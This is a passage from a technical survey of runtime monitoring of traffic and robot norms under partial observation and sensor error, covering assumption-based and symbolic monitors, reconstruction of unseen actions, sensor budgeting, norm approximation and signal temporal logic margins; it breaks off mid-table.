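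An assumption about how a system behaves can also let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. Cimatti and colleagues model an assembly line in which bottles receive one ingredient at the first position and another at the second. The rule requires every bottle at the third position to contain both. In their example, the first filling fails because of a fault that the monitor cannot observe. A monitor with the model reports the violation at step 6, before the bottle has left the first position, because in the model the missing ingredient cannot be added later. Without the model, the monitor reports it at step 10, once the bottle has reached the third position.

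To test a wider range of norms, Cimatti and colleagues built monitors for 55 common specification patterns, with and without the assumption that a certain event happens at most twice. Eight of the patterns could reach a conclusive verdict only under the assumption. One of these is "every request is eventually followed by a response", which is like R2 without its deadline. If responses are limited to two and both have happened, a further request can never get one, so the monitor can report a violation. With the assumption, fifteen monitors gave earlier verdicts on some traces, but only five did so on more than 50 of the 500 random traces, so the assumption rarely helped for most of the patterns. Cimatti and colleagues call it somewhat artificial.

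A limit of 3 seconds is awkward to express when the monitor counts steps rather than clock time. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) extends the method to assumptions written as timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks. Observations can be uncertain in both content and time, so a monitor could process a report that a pedestrian stepped onto the crossing at some moment between 0 and 0.4 seconds. The monitor handles whole ranges of clock values together instead of checking each one. Speed remains a problem, particularly when the assumption combines several automata, as a model of a vehicle, a pedestrian and a traffic light probably would.

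Like a standard monitor, a possible-run monitor gives no new information after a conclusive verdict. Restarting it would allow new verdicts but discard everything it had inferred, including where the pedestrian behind the bus could be. Cimatti and colleagues add a reset that merges the two sets of states, which drops the old verdict but keeps these inferences, and then evaluates the norm from the current moment.

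### When an assumption is false

The 3-second assumption fails when a pedestrian steps onto the crossing, sees the vehicle and steps back onto the kerb within a second. If this happens behind the bus, the monitor reports a violation at t = 2 s although the crossing was empty.

Sometimes the observations show that the assumption is wrong. Suppose the bus moves at t = 2.5 s and the camera shows an empty crossing. No run that respects the assumption fits this trace, so both sets of states are empty. By the usual definitions, the monitor could then report "satisfied" and "violated" at once, since any statement is true of all the members of an empty set. Cimatti and colleagues therefore add a fourth verdict, "out of model", for observations that contradict the assumption. It can replace a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated", so those verdicts are final only as long as the assumption holds. *Assumption-Based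 Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) extends the approach, including the check on the assumption, to systems with infinitely many possible states.

The check detects only contradictions that appear in the trace. If the bus stays where it is until t = 4 s, an empty crossing at that time is consistent with the assumption, and the false violation remains. This is a serious limitation, because engineers need assumptions most where sensor coverage is poorest, which is also where observations are least likely to reveal an error.

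Weaker assumptions are safer but produce fewer conclusive verdicts. An engineer could replace the 3-second rule with a limit on running speed. If the camera last detected the pedestrian 3 metres from the nearest edge of the crossing, and nobody runs faster than 6 metres per second, the pedestrian cannot have left within half a second. The monitor could then report a violation only if the vehicle entered during that half second. Cimatti and colleagues note that strengthening an assumption never makes a conclusive verdict inconclusive, so a monitor that reports many conclusive verdicts may be relying on an assumption that is too strong. Running a second monitor without the assumption, as they did in their experiments, shows which verdicts depend on it. It also leaves the vehicle with a working monitor after an "out of model" verdict, since the first monitor's sets of states are then empty and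 stay empty however many observations follow.

### Equations instead of lists of states

Quantities such as speed or distance have too many possible values to list. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) give each missing value a name and calculate with the name. In their introductory example, the sum of a computer's last three load readings must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but is known to lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7.

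A simpler monitor would store a range for the sum. After three readings the range is 10 to 14. At the fourth, the monitor adds 7 and subtracts the missing first reading, which has dropped out of the window, to get 12 to 20. The limit of 15 lies inside this range, so the verdict is inconclusive. A symbolic monitor represents the missing reading as a variable x. The sum is x + 9 after three readings and x + 9 + 7 − x = 16 after the fourth, which is a certain violation. The monitor that stores a range cannot reach this verdict because it does not record that the value it subtracts is the same one it added earlier. Three-valued logic misses the verdict at 60 km/h for the same reason.

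At each step, the symbolic monitor adds equations for the norm, the assumptions and the new readings to those it already has. It represents an inexact reading as a range, which accounts for bounded measurement error. A constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions has a solution, then tests whether the norm could be true and whether it could be false. If only one of these is possible, that is the verdict.

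The monitor simplifies its equations as it runs, because they would keep growing in number if it kept a name for every missing value. If two missing readings x and y matter from then on only through their sum, the monitor can replace both with one new name for x + y. Kallwies and colleagues prove that it can do this with a fixed amount of memory and without losing any verdict if all values are true or false, or if all are numbers combined by linear equations. No such guarantee is possible for norms that mix the two. In their counterexample, the possible values of a pair of quantities form a polygon that gains two edges with every missing input. A traffic rule that compares a speed with a limit under some condition mixes the two, but a rule as simple as R3 causes no difficulty because it accumulates nothing over time.

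In tests by Kallwies and colleagues, a symbolic monitor had a clear benefit on one task and little on the other. The first task was to decide whether a recorded car journey was a valid emissions test, using a specification of about 50 definitions. When the readings were inexact, the symbolic monitor reached the same final verdicts as one that used ranges. When some readings were missing, neither monitor reached a verdict unaided. However, the symbolic monitor could also use the assumption that speed and altitude change little between readings, which let it reach the correct verdict with up to 4 per cent of the inputs missing.

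The second task was to find heartbeats in an electrocardiogram of 2,700 readings, with bursts of consecutive missing values. The range-based monitor lost track after the first burst and never recovered. The symbolic monitor's output was uncertain around each burst and precise again afterwards. The researchers then added the assumption that heartbeats are more than 160 readings apart. In one case, this let the monitor infer that the missing values in a burst had been low, and so detect a heartbeat immediately after it. Filtering out heartbeats that came too close together did not help, because a filter provides no information about the missing values.

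Each reading took 25 milliseconds to process in the emissions test and 97 milliseconds in the heartbeat test, on an ordinary desktop processor. The slower time allows about ten readings per second, which is tight for a vehicle in traffic. However, the system tested was a prototype, and the researchers attribute part of the delay to a naive use of the solver.

### The cost of tracking possible runs, and how to reduce it

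The number of possible histories grows quickly, reaching about a million when one yes-or-no fact stays hidden for 20 steps. The monitor does not have to store them separately, because two histories that end in the same state have the same possible futures. Cimatti and colleagues therefore track sets of states.

These sets can still be very large. With 20 hidden yes-or-no facts there are about a million possible states at a single moment, and a model with n states has 2ⁿ different sets of them. A table of verdicts for every set would soon become too large to store in memory. Cimatti and colleagues instead store each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact form of logical formula that can describe a huge set briefly if the set has a regular structure. The work per observation then depends on the size of the model and the norm, and does not increase with the length of the drive.

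If this is still too slow, the monitor has to approximate. The approximation is sound as long as it only adds possible runs. If the norm fails on every run in the enlarged set, it also fails on every run in the original set, so a "violated" verdict remains correct. The same holds for "satisfied". However, the norm may have a different outcome on an added run than on the others, which turns a conclusive verdict into an inconclusive one. An added run may also fit observations that contradict the assumption, which delays or prevents an "out of model" verdict.

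Kallwies and colleagues use such an approximation for mixed norms. They replace the growing polygon with fixed lower and upper bounds for each remaining variable, which keeps memory constant but makes the region larger than necessary. Taleb and colleagues describe other methods that conservatively estimate all the verdicts a damaged trace could have produced. Three-valued logic is sound for a similar reason, since it treats linked unknowns as independent and so allows combinations that cannot occur. An engineer can therefore use it first and check the possible runs only when it returns "unknown", which saves time without losing a verdict.

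Removing possible runs can make a monitor miss a violation. A monitor that keeps only the thousand most likely states will be fast, but it may discard the state in which a pedestrian is standing behind the bus, and then report "satisfied" for a vehicle that drove onto an occupied crossing.

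## Inferring unseen actions and choosing what to observe

A monitor for several robots or vehicles usually observes only some of their actions. Traffic authorities, for instance, put speed radars in only a few places because radars are expensive to install and maintain. When a monitor observes too little to check a norm, Dastani and colleagues describe two remedies, which are to give the monitor more information or to weaken the norm until the monitor can check it. Sometimes the monitor can also infer an unobserved action from its effects, which requires no new equipment and no change to the norm.

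### What one sighting proves

*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) considers norms that oblige or forbid an agent to take a particular action. An agent here is any robot, program or person that acts independently. Once the monitor determines that such a norm applies, its verdict depends on what it observed.

| | Saw the action | Did not see it, but saw what every agent did | Did not see it, and missed some agents |
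|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Fulfilled | Violated | Unknown |
| Prohibition | Violated | Fulfilled | Unknown |

Seeing the action once is enough to show that a prohibition like R1 was violated or that an obligation like R2 was fulfilled. Failing to see it proves neither violation nor compliance, unless the monitor saw what everyone did instead. Suppose a street camera covers half of a road. If it films a vehicle driving onto an occupied crossing, the vehicle has violated R1. If it never films the vehicle pulling over for a siren, the vehicle may still have complied with R2 in the other half of the road. A monitor with few cameras therefore catches some forbidden actions but hardly any neglected duties, so its violation statistics will be skewed towards prohibitions.

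All this assumes that reported observations are true. Modgil, Oren and colleagues show in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* that this assumption can fail when the observer has something to gain. If a payment counts as made only when the supplier reports it, a supplier who has been paid can stay silent and have the buyer punished. If the buyer's own message counts, the buyer can send it without paying. Modgil and colleagues therefore require the parties to agree beforehand on which observations count and whom they trust to report them. A vehicle that reports its own compliance by radio raises the same problem as the buyer, because it could say it has cleared the lane when it has not.

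### Reconstructing a missed action

In Criado and Such's main example, three robots move between six offices, a to f. Each robot moves to a connected office at every step, and a norm forbids it from entering an office that another robot occupies at the start of the step. Cameras cover only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f.

| Robot | Start | First move | On camera? | Second move | On camera? |
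|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | a | To b | Yes | To c | Yes |
| r2 | d | To a | No | To e | No |
| r3 | e | To a | No | To b | Yes |

In the first step, r2 and r3 both enter office a, which r1 occupied at the start, so both violate the norm. A monitor that considers only the moves it saw finds neither violation. Reconstruction proceeds as follows:

1. Collect what is certain about the situation before the step. The monitor knows the starting positions: r1 in a, r2 in d, r3 in e.
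2. Collect what is certain about the situation afterwards. The camera saw r1 go to b. It also sees r3 leave office a in the second step, so r3 must have been in a by the end of the first. The position of r2 is unknown.
3. For each unseen robot, list the moves that fit both situations. From d, r2 could have gone to a or e. From e, r3 could have gone to a, d or f, but only a fits.
4. Combine these moves into complete explanations. There are two: r3 went to a and r2 went to a, or r3 went to a and r2 went to e.
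5. Accept whatever the explanations have in common, which is r3's move to a.

The monitor can now report that r3 violated the norm. It also adds the move to its records, which narrows down the robots' possible positions for the next step. The verdict comes one step late because the monitor needed r3's second move to detect the violation.

The two explanations differ on where r2 went, but r1 occupied office a and r3 occupied office e, so either move was a violation. Criado and Such call this a "discovered" violation, in contrast to an "identified" one, where the monitor knows which action the agent took. If the monitor has to name an action, they suggest presuming innocence and choosing the less serious one. In the example, the monitor correctly reports a violation but names the move to e, when r2 actually went to a. Criado and Such set aside whether an agent with only forbidden options is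 to blame. The norm may be badly designed, or the agent may have got itself into that position.

### Two ways to search, and what they found

Criado and Such compare two versions of this process. Full reconstruction follows the five steps above and tests explanations that cover all unseen agents together. Approximate reconstruction lists each agent's possible actions separately. When only one possible action remains for an agent, the monitor records it and checks the other agents again, because the new information may rule out some of their possible actions.

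The approximate version ignores conditions that link the actions of different agents. Suppose lifting a crate takes two robots, and the cameras show all robots but one busy elsewhere. Full reconstruction rules out that the unseen robot lifted the crate, while the approximate version keeps lifting as one of that robot's possible actions. Like other approximations that only add possibilities, this one is sound but can miss violations.

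Oddly, the full version misses r2's violation because it looks only for actions that all explanations share. Only the approximate version tests whether every option an agent had was forbidden. The full version would catch such violations if it compared the verdict for each explanation instead of the actions, as possible-run checking does.

The approximate version needs far less computation than full reconstruction. If ten unseen robots each had four possible moves, full reconstruction would have to consider over a million combinations, while the approximate version would consider only 40 individual moves. The computation grows exponentially with the number of agents for full reconstruction, but only with the square of that number for the approximate version.

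Criado and Such tested both by simulating robots that moved at random through randomly generated buildings, for 100 steps in each of 100 runs. Full reconstruction was feasible only in small buildings, with 3 to 10 offices and 2 to 5 robots. The table gives the percentage of violations detected in these small buildings.

| Corridors with cameras | Seen moves only | Full | Approximate (identified + discovered) |
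|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 |
| 40% | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 |
| 60% | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 |
| 80% | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 |

In larger simulations, with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, the gain was smaller. With cameras in 40 per cent of corridors, approximate reconstruction raised detection from 31 to 52 per cent. The layout mattered even more. Detection rose from 51 to 98 per cent when there were only as many corridors as offices, which left robots few possible routes, but only from 42 to 56 per cent when corridors linked every pair of offices.

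A second set of simulations used random actions and norms, including actions that depended on one another. Full reconstruction was better by about 18 per cent on average. For example, when the monitor observed 60 per cent of actions in groups of up to five agents, full reconstruction detected 68 per cent of violations and the approximate version 55 per cent, compared with 42 per cent without reconstruction. With large groups, the benefit again shrank as the number of possible actions grew. The approximate version detected 98 per cent of violations when agents had two possible actions, compared with 53 per cent without reconstruction, but only 39 per cent when they had 128, compared with 31 per cent.

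In these simulations, the monitor always observed when an agent did nothing, and an agent did nothing only when no other action was possible. This large advantage, which a roadside camera rarely has, is why the approximate version could detect 44 per cent of violations in large groups without observing any other action.

### Choosing sensors on a budget

Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, asks which sensors to install when the budget cannot cover them all. Her example is a smart home with three prohibitions: nobody may raise the thermostat, nobody may lower it, and nobody may open the window while the air conditioner is on. The budget is 5 units. A sensor on the air conditioner, which also covers the thermostat, costs 5, and a window sensor costs 1.

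In this model, an installed sensor records every occurrence of the actions it covers, so if it has no record of such an action, the action did not happen. When a sensor covers the relevant action but has not recorded it by the time the norm expires, an obligation to perform the action has been violated and a prohibition on it has been fulfilled. The owner can therefore determine in advance which norms a set of sensors can check always, only sometimes, or never.

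Criado assigns each set of sensors a value based on how much of each norm it covers. Each norm has an action, conditions that bring the norm into force and conditions that end it. A norm's coverage is the fraction of these three parts that the sensors can reveal, and the value of the set is the sum of the coverage of all norms. The air-conditioner sensor fully covers the two thermostat norms and two of the three parts of the window norm, so its value is 1 + 1 + 2/3 = 8/3. The window sensor reveals only the opening of the window, so its value is 1/3. Using both sensors would give a value of 3 but exceed the budget, so the monitor chooses the air-conditioner sensor.

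Suppose someone then turns on the air conditioner, raises the thermostat and opens the window. The chosen sensor reveals the first violation but not the second. The window sensor would have revealed neither, because an open window is a violation only if the air conditioner is on.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Criado uses an existing method that builds two sets and keeps the better one. It builds the first by repeatedly adding the sensor that increases coverage most, and the second by repeatedly adding the sensor with the most coverage per unit of cost. She proves that coverage has diminishing returns, meaning that a sensor never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. For measures with this property, the method always reaches at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32 per cent, of the best possible value, and usually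 much more. She also proves that the monitor is sound if it knows the complete initial state, its observations are accurate, and nothing changes except through the agents' actions.

The guarantee applies to coverage, not to the detection of violations. The window sensor has a coverage score of 1/3 even though it cannot show on its own whether any norm was violated. Similarly, a microphone that detects sirens is useless for R2 without a record of the vehicle's lane, and that record is nearly useless without the microphone. Detection can therefore improve sharply when the second sensor is added, while coverage rises by the same amount with each sensor.

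Criado ran 1,000 random simulations for each setting. Her monitor detected 7 to 16 per cent more violations and fulfilments than one that bought the cheapest sensors until the money ran out. In scenarios small enough to try every combination of sensors, it detected 83 to 89 per cent as many as the best combination. Another monitor predicted the agents' next actions and chose new sensors at every step. When the budget varied, this monitor detected slightly more than Criado's, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Criado's took 71 to 94 per cent less time.

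The result was different when agents pursued goals instead of acting at random. On four standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering goods, Criado's monitor detected 17 to 114 per cent more than the one that kept switching. The agents had so many options that their next action was hard to predict. A monitor that switches also cannot establish that an action never happened if it stopped watching for it halfway through. Ferrando and Malvone's reactive monitor, which also switches, has the same difficulty with any norm that requires uninterrupted observation. The norms in Criado's tests were random even in the planning problems, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the monitors would perform with real rulebooks.

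Real sensors also sometimes miss actions they are supposed to cover. Criado shows that when this can happen, not observing an action again doesn't prove that it didn't occur. The monitor can then detect only fulfilled obligations and violated prohibitions, as in the first column of the table on sightings.

### Replacing a norm that the monitor cannot check

If better sensors are unavailable, an engineer can give the monitor a different norm. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) uses the example of a ring road with a 60 mph limit at position 2. The prohibition on speeding comes into force at position 1 and ends at position 3, and cars drive at 60, 70 or 80 mph. The camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70, so the monitor cannot distinguish a compliant car at 60 from a speeding one at 70 and cannot fully check the norm. The best substitute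 norm forbids speeds above 70 at position 2.

In general, the method rewrites each part of the norm using only facts the monitor can observe. A narrower version of a part is true only when the original is certainly true, while a wider version is true whenever the original might be true.

| Part of the norm | Substitute for an obligation | Substitute for a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Condition that triggers it | Narrower | Narrower |
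| Required or forbidden behaviour | Wider | Narrower |
| Deadline or end | Narrower | Wider |

Each choice favours the agent. The substitute for R2 would apply only when an emergency vehicle is certainly approaching, accept any position that might count as clear, and expire only when ten seconds have certainly passed.

Alechina and colleagues prove that every violation of the substitute is also a violation of the original norm, as long as the assumed relations between the observable facts and the norm are correct. The substitute does miss some violations, such as a car at 70 mph, but they prove that any other substitute of this kind misses at least as many. Computing the substitute can take exponential time, and they show that a much faster method is unlikely to exist. The paper contains no experiments.

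Compliance with the substitute does not imply compliance with the original, so a sound monitor must report "inconclusive" when the substitute is satisfied. Confirming compliance would require a second substitute that is stricter than the original. With this camera, the second substitute would have to forbid driving through position 2 at any speed, because the camera can never confirm that a car is driving at 60.

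Since the method handles one norm at a time, it can also miss violations that follow from two norms together. For example, one norm might set a limit of 30 km/h near pedestrians and another a limit of 50 km/h otherwise. If the monitor cannot observe pedestrians, neither norm's substitute applies. A vehicle at 60 km/h then goes unreported, as it does under three-valued logic, even though it violates one of the two norms whether or not pedestrians are near.

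Criado and Such object that nobody can rewrite a law or a contract to suit a monitor. An engineer can instead leave the law as it is and change only what the monitor checks, but others may learn what it checks. Alechina and colleagues point out that agents that reason about norms want to know which ones are really in force before deciding whether to comply. A manufacturer that adjusts its vehicle until the monitor stops reporting violations may end up with a vehicle that drives at 70.

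### From offices to roads

None of these studies monitored a real street, and reconstructing unseen actions depends on several conditions that a street does not meet. The first is a complete list of possible actions. The office robots can only move, and they must move at every step. If they could also wait, r2 might have stayed in office d, and its violation would no longer be certain. The conclusion about r3 would still hold, because r3 is known to have changed offices. Suppose a car disappears from one street camera and reappears on another, and the only listed route between them is a bus lane. The monitor would report a violation, but the car may have cut across a petrol station, a route missing from the list.

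Adding "anything else" to the list of actions would restore soundness but make almost every verdict inconclusive. Physical limits work better than lists. If two cameras 1 kilometre apart by the shortest route record the same car 60 seconds apart, its average speed was at least 60 km/h, so it must have exceeded 50 km/h whatever the driver did in between. Average-speed cameras rely on this inference. It yields a discovered violation of R3, in which the monitor can establish that the car was speeding but not when.

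Criado and Such also assume that the monitor knows how many agents there are. Without that number, it cannot tell whether it has seen everyone, and no one will have counted a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. This matters less for a monitor that checks only its own vehicle, because the vehicle's instruments record quite reliably whether it entered the crossing or left its lane. If the siren was real, the absence of a recorded lane change is therefore good evidence that the vehicle violated R2. The monitor tends instead to miss whatever triggers the norm, such as the pedestrian behind the van.

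In the office model, every change is also the predictable result of some agent's action. But on a street, a traffic light changes on a timer, wind can blow a bin onto the crossing, and a braking car can slide on ice. A monitor that attributes every change to somebody's action will sometimes infer an action that nobody took.

The intentions of other road users are even harder to infer. Intentions did not matter in the office, because the norm concerned only where the robots went. But a traffic rule may require drivers to stop for a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. Someone standing at the kerb may be waiting to cross or waiting for a bus, and the situation at each second is the same in both cases, so reconstruction returns both explanations. A monitor could estimate how likely each explanation is, but it would then sometimes report violations that never happened. It could instead wait until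 the person steps onto the road, but the vehicle may already have passed by then.

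## Measurement error and margins of compliance

Compliance with R3 depends only on the vehicle's speed, which the speedometer measures at every moment. But the reading can differ from the true speed by one or two kilometres per hour, so the monitor may be unable to give a verdict when the reading is close to the limit.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a notation for norms about measured quantities that change over time. It has the same operators as metric temporal logic, but its basic statements compare a number with a limit, as in v ≤ 50. Each formula also has a margin, which most of the literature calls "robustness". A run satisfies the formula if the margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. For R3 at a single moment, the margin is 50 − v, which is 3 km/h at a speed of 47 km/h and −10 km/h at 60 km/h.

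*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) defines the margin of a formula recursively, from the margins of its parts. Below, ρ(A, t) is the margin of formula A at time t.

| Formula | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) at time t |
| not A | −ρ(A, t) |
| A and B | min(ρ(A, t), ρ(B, t)) |
| A or B | max(ρ(A, t), ρ(B, t)) |
| G[a,b] A | the smallest ρ(A, s) for s from t + a to t + b |
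| F[a,b] A | the largest ρ(A, s) for s from t + a to t + b |
| A U[a,b] B | the largest value, for s from t + a to t + b, of min(ρ(B, s), the smallest ρ(A, r) for r from t until s) |

"Always" takes the minimum margin over the run because the condition must hold at every moment. If the speeds are 47, 49 and 46 km/h, the margins are 3, 1 and 4, so the margin of R3 is 1. "Eventually" takes the maximum because the condition needs to hold at only one moment.

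R2 needs a measured quantity before it can have a useful margin. Let c be the distance in metres between the vehicle and its old lane, negative while any part of the vehicle is still inside. A yes-or-no fact such as "siren" can have a margin of plus or minus infinity, just as the statement "true" has an infinite margin in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026). "If siren, then F[0,10] clear" means "not siren, or F[0,10] clear", so its margin is the larger of the margins of those two parts. When a siren starts, "not siren" has a margin of minus infinity, so the larger margin is the largest c that the vehicle reaches in the next ten seconds. At every other moment the margin is plus infinity, which does not affect the minimum that the G at the front takes over time. The margin of R2 is therefore the smallest margin for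 any siren, which belongs to the one the vehicle handled worst.

This margin does not depend on how long a violation lasts or how soon a requirement is met. Driving at 60 km/h gives −10 whether it lasts one second or ten minutes. A vehicle that gets 0.4 metres clear of its lane after two seconds has the same margin as one that does so at the last moment. Halder and colleagues list many alternatives, including margins that average or accumulate over time and margins measured in seconds. With a plain average, an hour at 40 km/h would cancel out a minute at 60, so the sign would no longer show whether the vehicle complied. The version with minimum and maximum remains the most common in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

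### From a reading to an interval

Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h and the speedometer reads 48.8 km/h with an error of at most 1.5 km/h. The true speed lies between 47.3 and 50.3 km/h, so the margin below the limit lies between −0.3 and 2.7 km/h. The vehicle may be complying or speeding, so the verdict is inconclusive. The monitor could report "satisfied" if both ends of the margin's interval were positive, and "violated" if both were negative.

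Intervals pass through the recursive formulas one end at a time. "Not" turns the interval from l to u into the interval from −u to −l. For "and" and "always", the new lower end is the smallest of the lower ends and the new upper end is the smallest of the upper ends. "Or" and "eventually" take the largest of each instead. Four readings, each with an error of at most 1.5, give these results for the driving so far:

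| Reading | True speed | Margin now | Margin so far | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44.0 | 42.5 to 45.5 | 4.5 to 7.5 | 4.5 to 7.5 | Satisfied |
| 48.8 | 47.3 to 50.3 | −0.3 to 2.7 | −0.3 to 2.7 | Inconclusive |
| 46.0 | 44.5 to 47.5 | 2.5 to 5.5 | −0.3 to 2.7 | Inconclusive |
| 52.0 | 50.5 to 53.5 | −3.5 to −0.5 | −3.5 to −0.5 | Violated |

The third reading is clearly below the limit, but it does not remove the doubt about the second. That doubt no longer matters after the fourth reading, because the vehicle was certainly speeding by then.

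### Samples that have not arrived

Deshmukh and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to the rest of the drive. They treat each sample received so far as an exact value and each future sample as the full range of values the quantity can take. If the vehicle's speed is always between 0 and 130 km/h, the margin of R3 at a future moment is between −80 and 50. After an hour with a top speed of 47 km/h, the margin of R3 for the whole drive is between −80 and 3. The upper end falls whenever the vehicle reaches a new top speed, and once it is negative, nothing the vehicle does later can undo the violation.

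For a single siren, the lower end of the interval can also rise. Suppose c can range from −3 to 3 metres and a siren starts at t = 3 s. At t = 8 s the highest value of c so far is −1.2 metres, so the margin is between −1.2 and 3. At t = 11 s the vehicle is 0.4 metres clear, so the interval becomes 0.4 to 3 and the verdict for this siren is "satisfied".

Deshmukh and colleagues do not cover measurement error, but an engineer could account for it by entering a sample that has arrived as the interval from 47.3 to 50.3 instead of the single value 48.8. The rest of the arithmetic stays the same.

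Their algorithm stores intervals for each part of the formula and updates only those that a new sample affects. For an "eventually" with a time window, it discards a sample when a later one is larger, because the earlier one can no longer be the maximum. For R3 it needs to store only the smallest margin so far. They tested it on a simulated diesel engine, stopping each simulation as soon as the verdict was certain. Under one requirement, 801 of 1,000 simulations stopped early, and the total time fell from 33.4 to 26.2 hours. Under another, none could stop early, and monitoring added less than 0.2 per cent to the total time.

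They also state, incorrectly, that the recursion gives the narrowest correct interval for every formula. The interval can be too wide when a formula mentions the same quantity twice. For example, every run satisfies "v ≤ 50 or not v ≤ 50". For a sample that has not arrived, the first half has a margin between −80 and 50 and the second half between −50 and 80, so the recursion returns −50 to 80. This interval is correct but too wide because the calculation treats one unknown speed as two, and three-valued logic misses some verdicts for the same reason.

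### Errors that move together

Measurement error is more likely to make a verdict inconclusive when a norm compares two measurements, because the errors can add up. Suppose a rule requires vehicles to slow by at least 5 km/h between two signs, and the readings at the signs are 52.0 and 46.5 km/h. If each reading can be off by up to 1.5 km/h, independently of the other, the true speed is between 50.5 and 53.5 km/h at the first sign and between 45.0 and 48.0 km/h at the second. The drop is then between 2.5 and 8.5 km/h, so the verdict is inconclusive.

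If the error comes from a calibration fault, it is probably the same value, o, at both signs. The true drop is then (52.0 − o) − (46.5 − o) = 5.5 for any o, so the vehicle has met the rule with a margin of 0.5. Interval arithmetic fails to show this, as it does in the load example of Kallwies and colleagues.

Most sensors have both a constant offset and random error. Random error of up to n in each reading can change the measured drop by up to 2n, so here the monitor can confirm compliance if n is at most 0.25, however large the offset is.

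Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022), in *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, build this distinction into the monitor. They follow ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurements, and treat each reading as the sum of the true value, an offset and noise. The offset is unknown but stays the same for the whole series of readings, while the noise can differ each time. Sensor data sheets routinely list a maximum for each. Visconti and colleagues had earlier assumed a separate error for every reading, in *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021). The newer method works as follows:

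1. Write one equation per reading, with a single shared variable for the offset and a new variable for each noise term.
2. Add the norm as a formula about the true values.
3. Use a constraint solver to reach a verdict, as the symbolic monitor of Kallwies and colleagues does.

Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that this monitor is sound and that it returns "inconclusive" only when the readings fit both compliance and violation. Their proof covers norms with bounded time limits whose basic statements are linear, meaning they add quantities together or multiply them by constants. The method can also represent sensor errors that grow with the measured value, as a speedometer's do when the tyres are worn, but it then needs a more general solver.

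### What a shared offset can prove

The first example in the paper concerns a quantity that must stay between 2 and 5. Two of the readings are 5.7 and 2.6, and each can be wrong by up to 1. Both true values could comply if the errors differ, for example at 4.9 and 2.4. But if the whole error is one constant offset, the true values are 3.1 apart, as the readings are. The permitted band is only 3 wide, so at least one true value lies outside it. The monitor can then report a violation but cannot determine at which of the two moments it happened.

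The paper, however, wrongly claims that the violation is still certain when the error is divided into an offset of up to 0.5 and noise of up to 0.5. With an offset of 0.3, and noise of 0.5 in the first reading and none in the second, the true values are 4.9 and 2.3, both permitted. The conclusion holds only if the noise is below 0.05, because a total of 0.1 across the two readings is enough to explain the excess. The mistake is in the example and not in the method, since a solver given these equations would find the compliant values. The example does show that a violation inferred from linked errors can depend on a very small amount of noise.

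In a second example, the quantity y must stay at or above 0.2 for five steps, and the monitor has a model of how y changes but readings for only the first and last steps. The solver proves a violation, but the model alone is enough to prove it. Under the model, y at the last step is the negative of y at the first, plus or minus a disturbance of at most about 0.24. If y starts at 0.2 or more, it therefore ends no higher than about 0.04, which is below the required 0.2. The example is better evidence for the value of assumptions about the system than for the treatment of measurement error.

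A peer reviewer of *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* asked how anyone knows the two error limits, and whether the method is still sound if they are guesses. The published paper describes the data sheet as a contract between the manufacturer and the engineer, and makes every verdict conditional on the sensor meeting it. A sensor that drifts slowly as it warms up would break that contract even if its total error stayed within the listed maximum, because the contract requires a constant offset.

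The same reviewer asked whether solvers could handle a norm that spans 200 time steps. Finkbeiner and colleagues examine only small examples, one of which took 9.4 milliseconds with a suitable solver. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, but the proof relies on readings that carry no information, and they expect real sensors to produce easier problems.

### Limiting the number of error variables

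A monitor that introduces a new noise variable for every reading needs more and more memory. *Stream-based Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, by Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose position the monitor calculates by adding up measured distances, each with its own noise. The monitor can merge noise variables that affect the result only through their sum, as Kallwies and colleagues do with missing readings. This keeps memory constant for a robot that moves in a fixed set of directions.

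For a robot that can move in any direction, each reading affects the two coordinates in different proportions, so the noise variables no longer combine exactly. In *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty*, Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) represent the robot's possible positions as a zonotope, a symmetrical shape with one pair of parallel edges for each noise variable. When the shape has too many edges, the monitor replaces it with a simpler, slightly larger one. They simulated a robot that had to stay out of part of a factory and compared six ways of simplifying the shape. The false-positive rate was 6.6 per cent for a plain box, which is what interval arithmetic produces, and between 2.5 and 4.2 per cent for the others. Every method took less than 100 microseconds per reading.

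Constant memory also means discarding old equations, so later readings cannot resolve earlier uncertain verdicts. For example, repeated position readings from a stationary robot could together narrow down the error and change a past verdict, but only if the monitor still has the earlier equations. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026) adds an offline analysis that tests whether any single set of true values satisfies the specification at all times. It can detect violations that the online monitor misses, such as the one with readings of 5.7 and 2.6, where each reading is consistent with compliance on its own.

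### Tightening the limit

An engineer can also allow for error by changing the limit and treating the readings as exact. If readings can be off by up to 1.5 km/h, a monitor that flags every reading above 48.5 km/h catches every violation of R3, because a vehicle going faster than 50 km/h always produces a reading above 48.5 km/h. A monitor that flags only readings above 51.5 km/h never flags a compliant vehicle.

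| Flag readings above | Speeding vehicles that may escape | Compliant vehicles that may be flagged |
|---|---|---|
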